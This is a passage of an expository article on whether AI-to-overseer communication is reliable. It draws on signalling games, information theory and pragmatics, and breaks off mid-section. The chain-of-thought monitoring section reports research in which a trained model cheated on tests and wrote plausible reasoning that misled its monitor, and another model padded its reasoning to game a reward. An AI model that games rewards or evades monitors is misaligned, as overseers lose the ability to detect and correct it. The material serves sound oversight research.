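# Reliability of learned communication between AI systems and their human overseers

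## What a learned protocol is and what relying on one requires

Learned communication between an AI system and its overseers is the exchange of signals that at least one side learned to use in training, without a complete codebook. An overseer is a person, or a tool acting for that person, that reads the system's messages or gives it feedback in order to judge and direct it. Signals pass in both directions. A person might mark an answer as good or bad, which changes the system. The system might also write out its reasoning or describe what it has done so that the person can decide whether to let it continue. In both cases the receiver has to interpret the signal and can get it wrong without anyone noticing.

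Most of these systems are language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. They write by making one such prediction after another. Developers usually train them further by reward. The model produces an answer, a person or another program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Three of the channels between these models and their overseers show the problem in different forms.

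In human feedback, the person is the sender and the machine is the receiver. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two, and training by reward turns those judgements into changes in behaviour. The effect of an approval depends on what the training procedure counts as approved.

The chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. The model uses this text as input when it continues, and an overseer can read the same text to monitor the model.

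The third channel is text that describes activations. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer (one stage of its processing) and one position in the text. A natural language autoencoder pairs a model trained to describe an activation in English with a second model trained to rebuild the activation from that description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that these descriptions differ from a chain of thought because a separate model writes them after the fact and they never influence what the monitored model does.

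### Lewis's signalling game

The standard model of how signals get their meaning comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). W. V. Quine and Morton White had argued that conventions are agreements, and that people could hardly have agreed on their first language without a language to agree in. Lewis replied that a convention requires no agreement, only a recurring situation in which people do well by coordinating their actions, and a way of coordinating that persists because each person expects it of the others.

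In a signaling game, a sender perceives the state of the world but can only produce signs. A receiver perceives only the signs but can act, and both care about the result. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe the sender's rule as a mapping from states to signs and the receiver's rule as a mapping from signs to acts. A protocol is such a pair of rules, though the receiver's rule may map signs to interpretations instead of acts.

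Lewis's own example is the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British are coming, Paul Revere can raise the defences, and they agree on one lantern for an attack by land and two for an attack by sea. Lepore and Stone set out the payoffs in *David Lewis on Convention*. Each man gets 1 if both use this code or both use its reverse, and 0 if they use different codes. Both outcomes in which their codes match are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither man can do better by changing his rule alone, and nothing about lanterns favours one over the other. On Lewis's account, two lanterns mean "by sea" because the two men have settled into using and answering them that way, and there is no further fact about what the signal means.

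A convention is an assignment of meanings to messages that a sender and receiver share, where another assignment would have served as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's general definition, which is more demanding. It requires that everyone conform to a regularity and expect the others to do so. Everyone must have roughly the same preferences, and must prefer that everyone conform if all but one do. There must also be an incompatible regularity that everyone would equally have preferred if the others had been following it. All of this must be common knowledge.

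AI training does not obviously supply common knowledge or players who reason about each other, but Brian Skyrms showed that the signaling game can work without them. According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith, Skyrms first replaced rational choice with natural selection, then observed that any process that keeps successful habits and drops unsuccessful ones resembles selection closely enough to play the same role. Reinforcement learning, the technical name for training by reward, is such a process. Suppose the sender and receiver both begin by choosing at random. When the receiver's act happens to suit the state, both get a reward. The sender then becomes slightly more likely to use that sign in that state, and the receiver slightly more likely to respond to that sign with that act. Each success makes the next one more likely, so early accidents influence the outcome. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that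 "which signaling system is selected is a matter of chance, not of salience."

The process can also stall. If the sender produces the same sign in every state, the receiver does best to ignore it and choose the act that works best on average across states. The sender then gains nothing by changing its signs, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, even though the signs carry no information.

A convention may not need two parties. *Convention for One Thought* (2026), which describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy, argues that single individuals develop arbitrary conventions to coordinate their past and future selves. A language model reading back its own chain of thought is in a similar position. It could consistently use a word in its own sense without harming its reasoning.

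### A job with four states

Suppose an AI system looks after a long computing job that is always running, paused, failed or awaiting approval. It reports the job's state to a program by sending one of four symbols, A, B, C or D. Training rewards both the system and the program whenever the program responds correctly to that state.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes that give each state its own symbol. The receiving program is a co-trained partner, meaning it was trained together with the sender, and it can score four out of four under any of these codes by applying the sender's code backwards. Let σ be the sender's rule from states to symbols and ρ the receiver's rule from symbols to states. The pair succeeds in state *s* when ρ(σ(*s*)) = *s*, and ρ = σ⁻¹ achieves this in all four states for every such σ. We therefore can't tell from a perfect training score which of the 24 codes the pair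 has adopted.

Now suppose an outside reader, a human operator who took no part in the training, interprets the same symbols using a card that lists their meanings: A running, B paused, C failed, D awaiting approval. If the learned code is equally likely to be any of the 24, each state has a one in four chance of having the symbol on the card, so the operator reads 4 × ¼ = 1 state correctly on average. The number read correctly varies considerably from code to code.

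| States the operator reads correctly | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 9 |

No code gets exactly three right, because if three symbols match the card, the fourth must match too. An operator who ignored the screen and always answered "running" would also be right about one state in four. On average, then, the card doesn't help the operator, even though the symbols separate all four states perfectly and the partner program reads them without error.

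A smaller mismatch does less damage and is harder to spot. Suppose the code matches the card except that C and D are swapped. The operator then reads two of the four states correctly. If the job is running 90 per cent of the time, paused 6 per cent, failed 2 per cent and awaiting approval 2 per cent, the operator's reading is correct 96 per cent of the time but wrong for every failure and every request for approval.

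Letters make the example look artificial, since nobody expects C to mean anything in particular. Put English words in their place and the operator no longer needs a card, because the words invite a face-value reading, an interpretation by their ordinary meaning. The arithmetic stays the same. As long as the partner program responds correctly, the reward does not separate a system that writes "paused" for a paused job from one that writes "paused" for a failed job. (Denamganaï proves a counterpart of this for natural language autoencoders.)

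The starting point does favour the ordinary code. In the models that Skyrms studied, the players' initial propensities decide which convention emerges, and a language model's initial propensities come from an enormous quantity of human writing. This gives English a long head start, but nothing in a reward of this kind protects the use of English.

### Reliable for whom, and about what

A protocol is reliable for a given reader, over a given range of situations and for a given set of distinctions, when that reader in those situations draws those distinctions correctly at a high enough rate. To make this exact, let *q*(*s*) be the category to which situation *s* belongs for the overseer's purposes, *m*(*s*) the message the sender produces in it, and *r* the reader's rule for turning messages into categories. For each category *c* the rate is

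R(*c*) = Pr[ *r*(*m*(*s*)) = *c* | *q*(*s*) = *c* ],

the probability that the reader arrives at *c* when *c* is in fact the case. Reliability requires a high R(*c*) for every category that matters. An average over categories would not do. The code with two symbols swapped averages 96 per cent at the frequencies above, and R(failed) is zero.

With the same swapped code, the co-trained partner has a rate of 1 in every category. So whether an AI system communicates reliably depends on who the reader is.

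The range of situations matters in two ways. First, how common each state is affects how far a reader can trust a particular message, even when every R(*c*) is high. If 1,000 reports include 10 from failed jobs and 990 from running ones, and the operator reads 99 per cent of each kind correctly, about ten readings of "failed" will be right and about ten will be false alarms. Second, some situations may not have come up before. If no job in training ever waited for approval, the reward never shaped the symbol for that state, so it could be anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Sugden has raised a more general version of this objection to models of how conventions arise. Any record of past agreement fits more than one rule for the future, including "as before until Tuesday, and differently afterwards", so two parties who have always agreed must also share a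 sense of which patterns to carry forward. People mostly share this sense, but an overseer has to test whether a trained system shares it with them.

Which distinctions matter depends on what the reader will do. Suppose the system uses C both for a failed job and for one awaiting approval. This does no harm if the operator walks over to look in either case, but it is a serious problem if a failure calls for a restart and a request calls for a signature. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) similarly defines misunderstanding as a divergence between the meaning a speaker intended and the one a listener reconstructs. The divergence must pass a threshold of materiality, which depends on its effect on conduct.

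Task success and fluency are both easy to mistake for reliability. The 24 codes show that task success implies little about whether an outside reader can rely on a message. A fluent message can also be false, since "The job has paused and should resume shortly" reads just as well when the job is dead. Denamganaï's account predicts similar errors in descriptions of activations, which can be well written and on the right theme but wrong in their details.

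Honesty concerns the sender's conduct, so a system with no tendency to mislead will still misinform an operator who interprets its messages using a different code. A sender can also lie in a code its audience understands. Lewis remarks that a man lying in Welsh is still using Welsh, though he violates its convention. The lie works because his neighbours know what his words mean. A liar who always swapped "running" and "failed" would even be a reliable source for anyone who knew the habit.

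Truth is a property of individual messages. In the example above, a system that always writes "running" sends a true message 90 per cent of the time, but its operator will never learn of a failure from its messages.

### Three levels, and the ways of failing

Three levels described by the mathematician Warren Weaver can help classify these problems. His *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) explained Claude Shannon's new theory of signal transmission to a wider audience. Level A concerns how accurately symbols are transmitted, level B how precisely they convey the sender's intended meaning, and level C whether the received meaning changes the receiver's conduct in the desired way. In the example, the letter C may arrive on the screen as a G (level A). It may arrive intact, but the operator may take it to mean a failure when the job is awaiting approval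 (level B). Or the operator may understand the request for approval and sign it without looking (level C).

Shannon's theory applies first to level A. Its central concept is channel capacity, the highest rate at which information can cross a noisy channel with as few errors as desired. Weaver warned readers not to confuse this "information" with meaning. It depends on the number of alternatives, so a free choice among four symbols amounts to log₂ 4 = 2 bits under all 24 codes. Abbaschian traces the gap to the assumption that both ends already know the encoding and decoding rules and that those rules stay fixed. Planer and Godfrey-Smith see Shannon's and Lewis's theories as complementary. Shannon assumed a willing sender and receiver and worked out what the channel would allow them, while Lewis took the channel as given and asked why anyone would send or listen.

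Asking the receiver whether he understood does not settle a Level B problem. Weaver notes that if Mr. Y asks "Do you now understand me?" and Mr. X answers "Certainly, I do", Mr. X may have misunderstood the question. In a footnote, Weaver quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley on a Mr. Krall, whose horses seemed to do arithmetic until an investigator showed they were reacting to movements of the trainer's head. When Krall asked the horses whether they could see such small movements, they spelled out an emphatic "No".

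Weaver thought that explanations could make the difficulty tolerable but never eliminate it, provided the meaning of their words was already reasonably clear from use. In ordinary conversation, people reduce the difficulty by constantly correcting misunderstandings. Abbaschian cites findings that someone stops to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, and that people are less likely to do so when they know they are addressing an artificial agent.

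The boundary between levels B and C is blurred, as Weaver admitted, and Lewis's theory does not sharpen it. Lepore and Stone object that the theory leaves meaning very coarse, since one lantern could be a report that the British are coming by land, an instruction to prepare the land defences, or both. An overseer will often need to know which is meant. For example, "Awaiting approval" can be a report on the job or a request to approve it. Abbaschian imagines an AI assistant in a defence ministry that mistakes a query for a directive because the two look nearly identical in writing.

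Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, name two tasks under the heading of communication: building a shared language, and overcoming mistrust and deception. Success at one is no guarantee of success at the other. Messages between AI systems and their overseers can fail through

- noise, when the message received differs from the message sent;
- mismatched conventions, when sender and reader attach different meanings to the same message;
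- drift, when further training moves a system's usage away from one its readers know;
- conflicting interests, when the sender does better if the reader is misled;
- hidden content, when an innocent-looking message carries something extra for a reader who knows the scheme (steganography).

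## Noise, capacity and what a limited reader can use

Noise has the most complete theory of any of these failures. Shannon proved an exact limit on how much information a signal can carry when part of it arrives wrong, and later work extends this limit to readers who can't fully use what they receive.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a variable *X* is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it:

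H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

H is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the computing job in the earlier example spent equal time in each of its four states, H would be 2 bits. At frequencies of 90, 6, 2 and 2 per cent, H is about 0.61 bits, because an operator who guesses "running" is usually right.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a message *Y* reduces that uncertainty:

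I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once the receiver has seen *Y*. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, called this the equivocation and used an example to show why counting errors is a poor substitute for it. A source sends 1,000 binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The equivocation is 0.081 bits per digit, so the rate is 919 bits a second. Subtracting the ten errors gives 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong. A receiver who ignores the channel and tosses a coin for each digit gets about 500 right but receives no information.

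The capacity *C* of a channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve across it. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem concerns a source that produces *H* bits a second and a channel with capacity *C*. If *H* is no greater than *C*, some code makes errors as rare as desired without slowing transmission. If *H* is greater, every code leaves an equivocation of at least *H* − *C*. Shannon proved that low-error codes exist without constructing one. He showed that the average error rate over a large group of codes was tiny, so at least one code in the group had to be that good.

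Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem assumes that the noise follows fixed probabilities and that sender and receiver have agreed on a code in advance. The code may also have to spread each message over a very long block of symbols, which delays decoding. A person answering questions about a model's behaviour does none of this coding, so the theorem's promise of near-perfect transmission doesn't automatically apply. Its upper limit on the rate of reliable transmission still applies, because that limit holds whatever code is used and even when there is no code.

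### An overseer who is wrong one time in five

Suppose an AI system wants to find out which of 1,024 possible instructions its overseer has in mind. That is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The system asks yes-or-no questions, and the overseer gives the wrong answer to each with probability 0.2, independently of the other answers. The most that one answer can carry is

C = 1 − H(0.2) = 1 − (0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.8 log₂ 1.25) ≈ 0.28 bits.

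This overseer needs at least about 10 / 0.278 ≈ 36 answers to convey the instruction, compared with ten for a faultless overseer. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), an average of log₂ *n* / (1 − H(*p*)) questions is necessary and sufficient to find one item among *n* with vanishing error, up to a correction that becomes relatively small as *n* grows. Accepting some risk of a wrong result saves few answers. A lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) implies that allowing an error probability of δ reduces the requirement by at most about a fraction δ, so a one-in-ten chance of ending on the wrong instruction would still require around 32 answers.

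The obvious way to handle a fallible overseer is to number the instructions in binary, ask about each of the ten digits several times and take the majority answer, which works but is slow. The last column below shows the results when the overseer instead misjudges a random fifth of the questions and gives the same wrong answer each time one of them is repeated.

| Times each question is asked | Total answers | All ten digits right, independent errors | All ten digits right, repeated errors |
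|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 50 | 55% | 11% |
| 9 | 90 | 82% | 11% |
| 15 | 150 | 96% | 11% |

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a much better scheme for independent errors, due to Horstein. The system keeps a probability for every candidate and always asks the question that splits the total probability in half. After a "yes" to "Is the number 512 or lower?", the lower half holds 80 per cent of the probability instead of 50. The next question is therefore "Is it 320 or lower?", because the first 320 numbers now hold exactly half. No answer permanently rules out a candidate, so later answers can correct an early mistake. Each question gets the full 0.28 bits from the overseer, because the system assigns equal probability to "yes" and "no" before it asks.

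Capacity depends on the kinds of errors an overseer makes as well as the overall error rate. Suppose an overseer says "yes" to every true statement and to 40 per cent of false ones. If true and false statements are equally common, this person is also wrong one time in five, but every "no" is correct. The capacity is about 0.41 bits, which reduces the number of answers needed to about 25. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) relates the number of questions to capacity for asymmetric channels of this kind. The reduction depends on the system having information about which kind of error is more common.

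### Errors that repetition leaves in place

The table's last column never improves because repeating a question produces no new evidence. If an overseer approves of confident-sounding reports whether or not they are true, the hundredth approval of the same report is no more evidence of its truth than the first. Asking other people helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. If more than half of the people an AI system could ask would get a question wrong, polling more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

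Shannon used "distortion" for a change that is the same every time, to distinguish it from noise. A receiver can undo distortion perfectly if it never turns two different signals into the same one. An overseer who always says the opposite of what he means still conveys a full bit per yes-or-no answer, if the receiver knows the habit. But an overseer who approves every confident report gives the same "yes" to true and false ones, so no decoding can recover which were true.

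Identifying an AI evaluator's bias requires evidence from another source. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers developers who supplement a limited number of human judgements with a larger number from an AI evaluator. In its model, further calls to the evaluator can average out its random variation, but they add no information about what people prefer, so the human sample has to correct the evaluator's bias.

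### What later processing cannot restore

This is a case of a more general rule, the data-processing inequality. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A summary of an overseer's answers can't carry more information about the intended instruction than the answers themselves. The same limit applies to a program trained on those answers to score new outputs, unless it also draws on another source of information about what the overseer wants.

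The ordinary data-processing inequality can't always be applied when people and AI systems respond to each other. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) models a person with a goal who acts, sees what happens and acts again. The person's actions depend on earlier events as well as the goal, so the simple chain from goal to actions to outcomes that the inequality requires does not hold. The proof instead uses directed information, which counts only what the inputs so far add to the prediction of the next output.

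Often an overseer doesn't need every detail to arrive. Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that keep the average loss within some tolerance *D*:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all reconstructions X̂ with average loss E[d(X,X̂)] ≤ D.

In this theory, "distortion" means the loss *d*, whatever caused it. If each of the instruction's ten digits can be wrong one time in ten on average, the requirement falls from 10 bits to 10 × (1 − H(0.1)) ≈ 5.3, or about 19 answers from the overseer who errs one time in five. The result depends on the choice of *d*, which here treats the ten digits as equally important. That would be a bad choice if one of them distinguished "delete the files" from "copy the files".

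### The Alignment Bottleneck

Models trained on human feedback still depart from what people want in systematic ways. They may flatter users or exploit flaws in how their work is scored. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) proposes that these departures occur partly because the people giving feedback have limited capacity.

Cao treats the person as two channels in a row, U → H → Y. *U* is what the person truly wants, *H* is the judgement they form and *Y* is the feedback they give, in a context *S* that the learner can also see. The first channel has a cognitive capacity and the second an articulation capacity. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about *U* than the smaller of these two capacities. C̄ is the average of this limit over contexts.

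The lower bound on error starts from *M* equally likely things the person might want, each with an action that suits it and none of the others. The suitable action has a loss of at most ε and any other at least ε + Δ. With capacity in bits, Fano's inequality, a standard result relating information to guessing errors, gives

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C̄ + 1) / log₂ M),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Suppose there are 1,024 possible targets, the loss is 0 for the right action and 1 for a wrong one, and the feedback carries 3 bits. Every learner will then choose wrongly at least 60 per cent of the time. Getting down to 10 per cent would take at least 8 bits.

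Cao pairs this lower bound with an upper bound on the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most the learner's average loss on its *m* training examples plus √((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2m), where KL measures how far training moved the learner from where it started. Cao shows that the expected KL is at most *m*C̄ plus other terms, so the capacity C̄ appears in both bounds.

The coupling is of limited use. Replacing KL with *m*C̄ cancels the *m*, so the penalty is at least √(C̄/2) however many examples there are, with capacity measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For a capacity of 3 bits, this minimum is slightly more than 1. No loss in the model exceeds 1, so the guarantee then rules nothing out. Measuring KL directly could still give a useful figure, but it wouldn't come from the capacity.

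Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome the floor. The theorem assumes that the learner acts on one feedback signal and that each training example has a freshly drawn target, a premise many readers will reject. If a person wants the same thing throughout and their errors are independent, *m* answers can carry up to *m* times the capacity of one. With 1,024 targets and 0.28 bits per answer, the floor disappears after 33 answers, in line with the calculation for the fallible overseer.

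A version of the claim holds if the person forms a single judgement *H* and all their answers come from it. The answers together, however many there are, can then carry no more information about *U* than *H* does. Cao's floor is therefore a reasonable description of systematic error, such as a rater's settled misconception, but a poor one of random slips.

The proof also assumes that the target is independent of the context, whereas a language model that has read a great deal of human writing can rule out many targets before receiving any feedback. Cao acknowledges that the two bounds describe different quantities unless one adds matching conditions, and lists measuring the capacities of real people as future work. Cao explains flattery as the result of a learner using up the useful signal and then fitting the quirks of the channel, which is consistent with the mathematics but does not follow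 from it.

### Partners of unequal capacity

Cao's model limits how much information the person can convey. The receiver may also be unable to make all the distinctions the sender makes. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies this with agents limited only by their number of memory states. An agent with little memory can't distinguish some histories of its environment that an agent with more memory can, so it treats them as one situation.

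In one toy environment, a sender with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes of history and a receiver with one state distinguishes 289. The sender can transmit *R* bits at each step, which allows 2^R different messages. If one of the receiver's classes contains more than 2^R of the sender's, at least two of those must share a message, and the receiver will sometimes confuse situations that call for different actions. When all classes are equally common, Nixon puts the critical rate at

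R_crit = log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 ≈ 1.43 bits per step.

Below that rate, no protocol can preserve everything the sender intends.

In simulation, errors fell sharply near 1.4 bits in this environment. The effect was weaker in RockSample, a standard planning benchmark with 257 states, where Nixon's measure of lost intent stayed above 0.73 at rates below the critical one and dropped to 0.52 above it. Giving the receiver two or three memory states instead of one brought the lowest achievable loss down to 0.17 and 0.11 respectively, a larger improvement than longer messages gave in that experiment.

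The critical rate is a rough guide even in the toy environment. It treats all classes as equally common. When Nixon accounted for how often each class occurred, the theoretical requirement fell from 1.43 bits to 0.29 under random behaviour and 0.08 under near-optimal behaviour. When Nixon instead required smaller errors over longer runs, the rates that worked in practice were 5 to 12 bits, compared with a reference of 0.43 to 2.29.

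Nixon applies the theory to a human overseer and a much more capable AI system, and acknowledges its limits. The theory predicts that communication gets harder as the gap in capacity grows, but it gives no figure for any real pair, because nobody knows how many classes a large model or a person distinguishes. The number of samples needed to estimate this could grow exponentially with memory. The main results also assume that the receiver's distinctions are a coarser version of the sender's, so they don't cover an overseer who knows things the AI system doesn't, such as why the files matter. And the count includes every distinction the sender can draw, though an overseer may need only a few of them to make a good decision.

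### Usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. They start with a set *V* of prediction rules, which represents what a particular reader is able to do. For each rule *f*, they measure how badly it predicts *Y* from *X* by the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*), where *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the rule gave to what actually happened. The usable information is the improvement that *X* makes possible:

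I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average score that any rule in *V* achieves without seeing *X*, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest that any rule in *V* achieves when it sees *X*. The reader must always be free to ignore *X*, so usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

An encrypted message shows the difference between Shannon information and usable information. Suppose half of all jobs fail, and an AI system sends a long encrypted log from which anyone with the key could tell whether its job failed. The log carries 1 bit of Shannon information about the failure, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. An operator without the key can do no better than estimate a 50 per cent chance of failure each time, so the usable information is practically zero. Decrypting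 the log raises the usable information to 1 bit if the operator can interpret the plain text.

Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, which they describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that there is no real conflict. Processing creates no new information in Shannon's sense and only makes existing information easier to use. A translation or clear summary can therefore help an overseer even though the inequality guarantees that it contains no new information.

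Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for complicated data such as text. Xu and colleagues prove that if *V* is simple enough, an estimate of usable information from samples approaches the true value as the number of samples grows.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a message improves a reader's decisions, using any measure of success the overseer chooses. This is useful when the overseer cares about something other than a score for predicted probabilities. By this standard, a message in French is worth nothing to a reader who knows only English. The paper uses the difference between what two readers gain from the same message to look for hidden content.

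### What a chain of thought adds for a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply these ideas to a program that reads a model's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought, *O* the output and *Y* the property of interest, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Some prompts invite cheating more than others, so a monitor that reads only the prompt will already be right some of the time. Let δ be the gain in accuracy when the best possible monitor reads the chain of thought as well. They prove that

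0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) is the information, in natural units, that the chain of thought adds about the property once the prompt is known. If it adds 0.02 units, accuracy can rise by 20 percentage points at most. If it adds nothing beyond the prompt, there is no gain at all, however detailed and readable it is.

A gain also requires that the chain of thought be informative about the output, but this isn't enough. They split that information into two parts:

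I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The right-hand side separates what the chain of thought reveals about the property from what it reveals about the rest of the output. For example, a chain of thought might describe at length which sorting method the model will use but omit that the model has copied in the test answers. It would then predict most of the program but be useless for detecting the cheating.

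Even relevant information may leave a monitor's verdicts unchanged. Suppose 10 per cent of outputs cheat, and reading the chain of thought moves the probability to 5 per cent in some cases and 30 per cent in others. The best guess is "honest" every time, so accuracy stays at 90 per cent. (An overseer could still use those probabilities to decide which outputs to inspect.)

A real monitor falls short of the best possible one for two reasons. It may misjudge what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning (the information gap), or it may fail to recognise cheating even when it sees the output (elicitation error). Using the monitored model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the model predicts its own outputs exactly, but it does not reduce elicitation error, which is expected to be the larger problem for current models.

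In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, was trained on tasks with a built-in way to cheat. In the coding task, the reward depended on two visible tests, so a program could pass by storing their answers. In the mathematics task, any negative number passed. In the third task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language that a computer can check, and an empty statement earned full reward if it compiled. A model of the same size read the prompts and chains of thought and judged whether each solution was genuine.

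In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when training gave no reward for fooling it. The trained model wrote plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps and then gave a cheating answer. A reward for passing the monitor made the problem worse in all three tasks.

Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. The reward compares the output's probability given its own chain of thought with its average probability across 16 chains of thought for the same prompt. With this reward, the model unlearned cheating in the coding task and never learned to cheat in mathematics. In the Lean task, it cheated less but did not stop.

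An AI judge also scored the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow them) and coverage (how fully they accounted for the answer). In the coding task, the model trained on the task reward alone scored 4.0 for legibility and 0.8 for coverage. Adding the monitor and information rewards raised coverage to 2.6 but left legibility almost unchanged, so the legibility score did not show how much the text left out.

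The information reward can be gamed. When a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, was told that its evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains of thought containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 4 to 55 per cent. The measured information rose only a little, and the judge found deliberate gaming in about 1 per cent of cases. But a chain of thought that only repeats the answer gives a monitor no information beyond the answer itself.

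The theory assumes that the property depends only on the prompt and the output, so it doesn't cover properties of the model itself, such as whether it knows that it is being tested. Under this assumption, the output always carries at least as much Shannon information about the property as the chain of thought does. When the chain of thought is better to read, it must be because its information is easier to use or arrives before the model acts.

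### The same information under another code

Mutual information and capacity depend on whether messages can be told apart, not on what each one means. The symbols in the earlier example carry 0.61 bits about the job whether or not the operator's card has "failed" and "awaiting approval" the wrong way round.

Usable information comes closer, because it depends on the reader, but it has a similar gap. It is defined by the best rule in *V* for the messages at hand. In practice, people find that rule by fitting it to examples whose true states are known, and those examples reveal what the symbols mean. If *V* includes a rule for each way of matching symbols to states, the swapped symbols still get the maximum score. The measure would detect the swap only if *V* contained just the reading on the operator's card and the option of ignoring the symbols. A monitor that learns from labelled examples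 can therefore show that failures are distinguishable in an AI system's messages, while a person who takes the same messages at face value keeps misreading them.

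## How an AI interprets its overseer's signals

An AI system that learns from people can receive a signal perfectly and still misinterpret it. Suppose an operator presses the stop button on a long computing job. The system can't tell from the press alone whether the operator thinks the job is worthless or only wants to postpone it. The right interpretation depends partly on what else the operator could have done. If the operator ignored a pause button, postponement is a much less likely explanation.

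Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general theory of feedback on this idea. They treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, *C*. A grounding function ψ links each option to some behaviour by the machine, and a reward function *r* gives the value of that behaviour to the person. The person picks option *c* with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

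where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the person almost always picks the best. The learner starts with some beliefs about *r* and uses Bayes' rule to revise them after each choice.

Each kind of feedback needs its own assumptions about *C* and ψ. When a person compares two behaviours, the options are those two behaviours. When a person switches a robot off, the options are switching it off and leaving it alone, and switching it off corresponds to whatever the robot had done so far followed by doing nothing. When a person pushes a robot's arm, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each corresponds to a smoothly altered version of the robot's path. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this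 model to several kinds of feedback and looks for the examples that would narrow down *r* the most.

The options a learner assumes the operator had can affect its conclusion more than the signal itself. Suppose an operator who wants the job ended values stopping at 1, pausing at 0 and carrying on at −1, while an operator who wants a delay values pausing at 1, stopping at 0 and carrying on at −1. Let β be 3 and the two kinds of operator be equally likely. After one press of the stop button, a learner that assumes the operator could only stop the job or let it carry on puts the chance that the operator wants the job ended at 51 per cent. A learner that assumes there was also a pause button puts it at 95 per cent. If the operator never noticed the pause button, the second learner is nearly certain without good reason. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk whenever the options are implicit, as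 they are in most feedback other than comparisons.

### The rational speech act model

Interpreting an overseer's words requires a further assumption, because people choose words with a listener in mind. The rational speech act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes this choice as a short chain of reasoning. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) set out the chain in three steps in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*.

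A literal listener hears an utterance *u* and rules out every state *s* in which it is false:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s).

P(*s*) is how likely the state *s* was beforehand, and T(*u*, *s*) is 1 if *u* is true in *s* and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

A pragmatic speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right state at little cost:

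S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(s | u) − cost(u)]).

The number α plays the same part as β in the model of feedback. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the utterance to the state that would have led such a speaker to choose it:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s).

Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose α is 1, saying any word takes no effort, and all three objects are equally likely. If the speaker means the blue circle, the literal listener would always pick it after hearing "circle" but only half the time after hearing "blue", so the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue". For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good. The table shows what happens when the speaker says "blue".

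| Object | Literal listener's probability | Chance that the speaker says "blue" for it | Pragmatic listener's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

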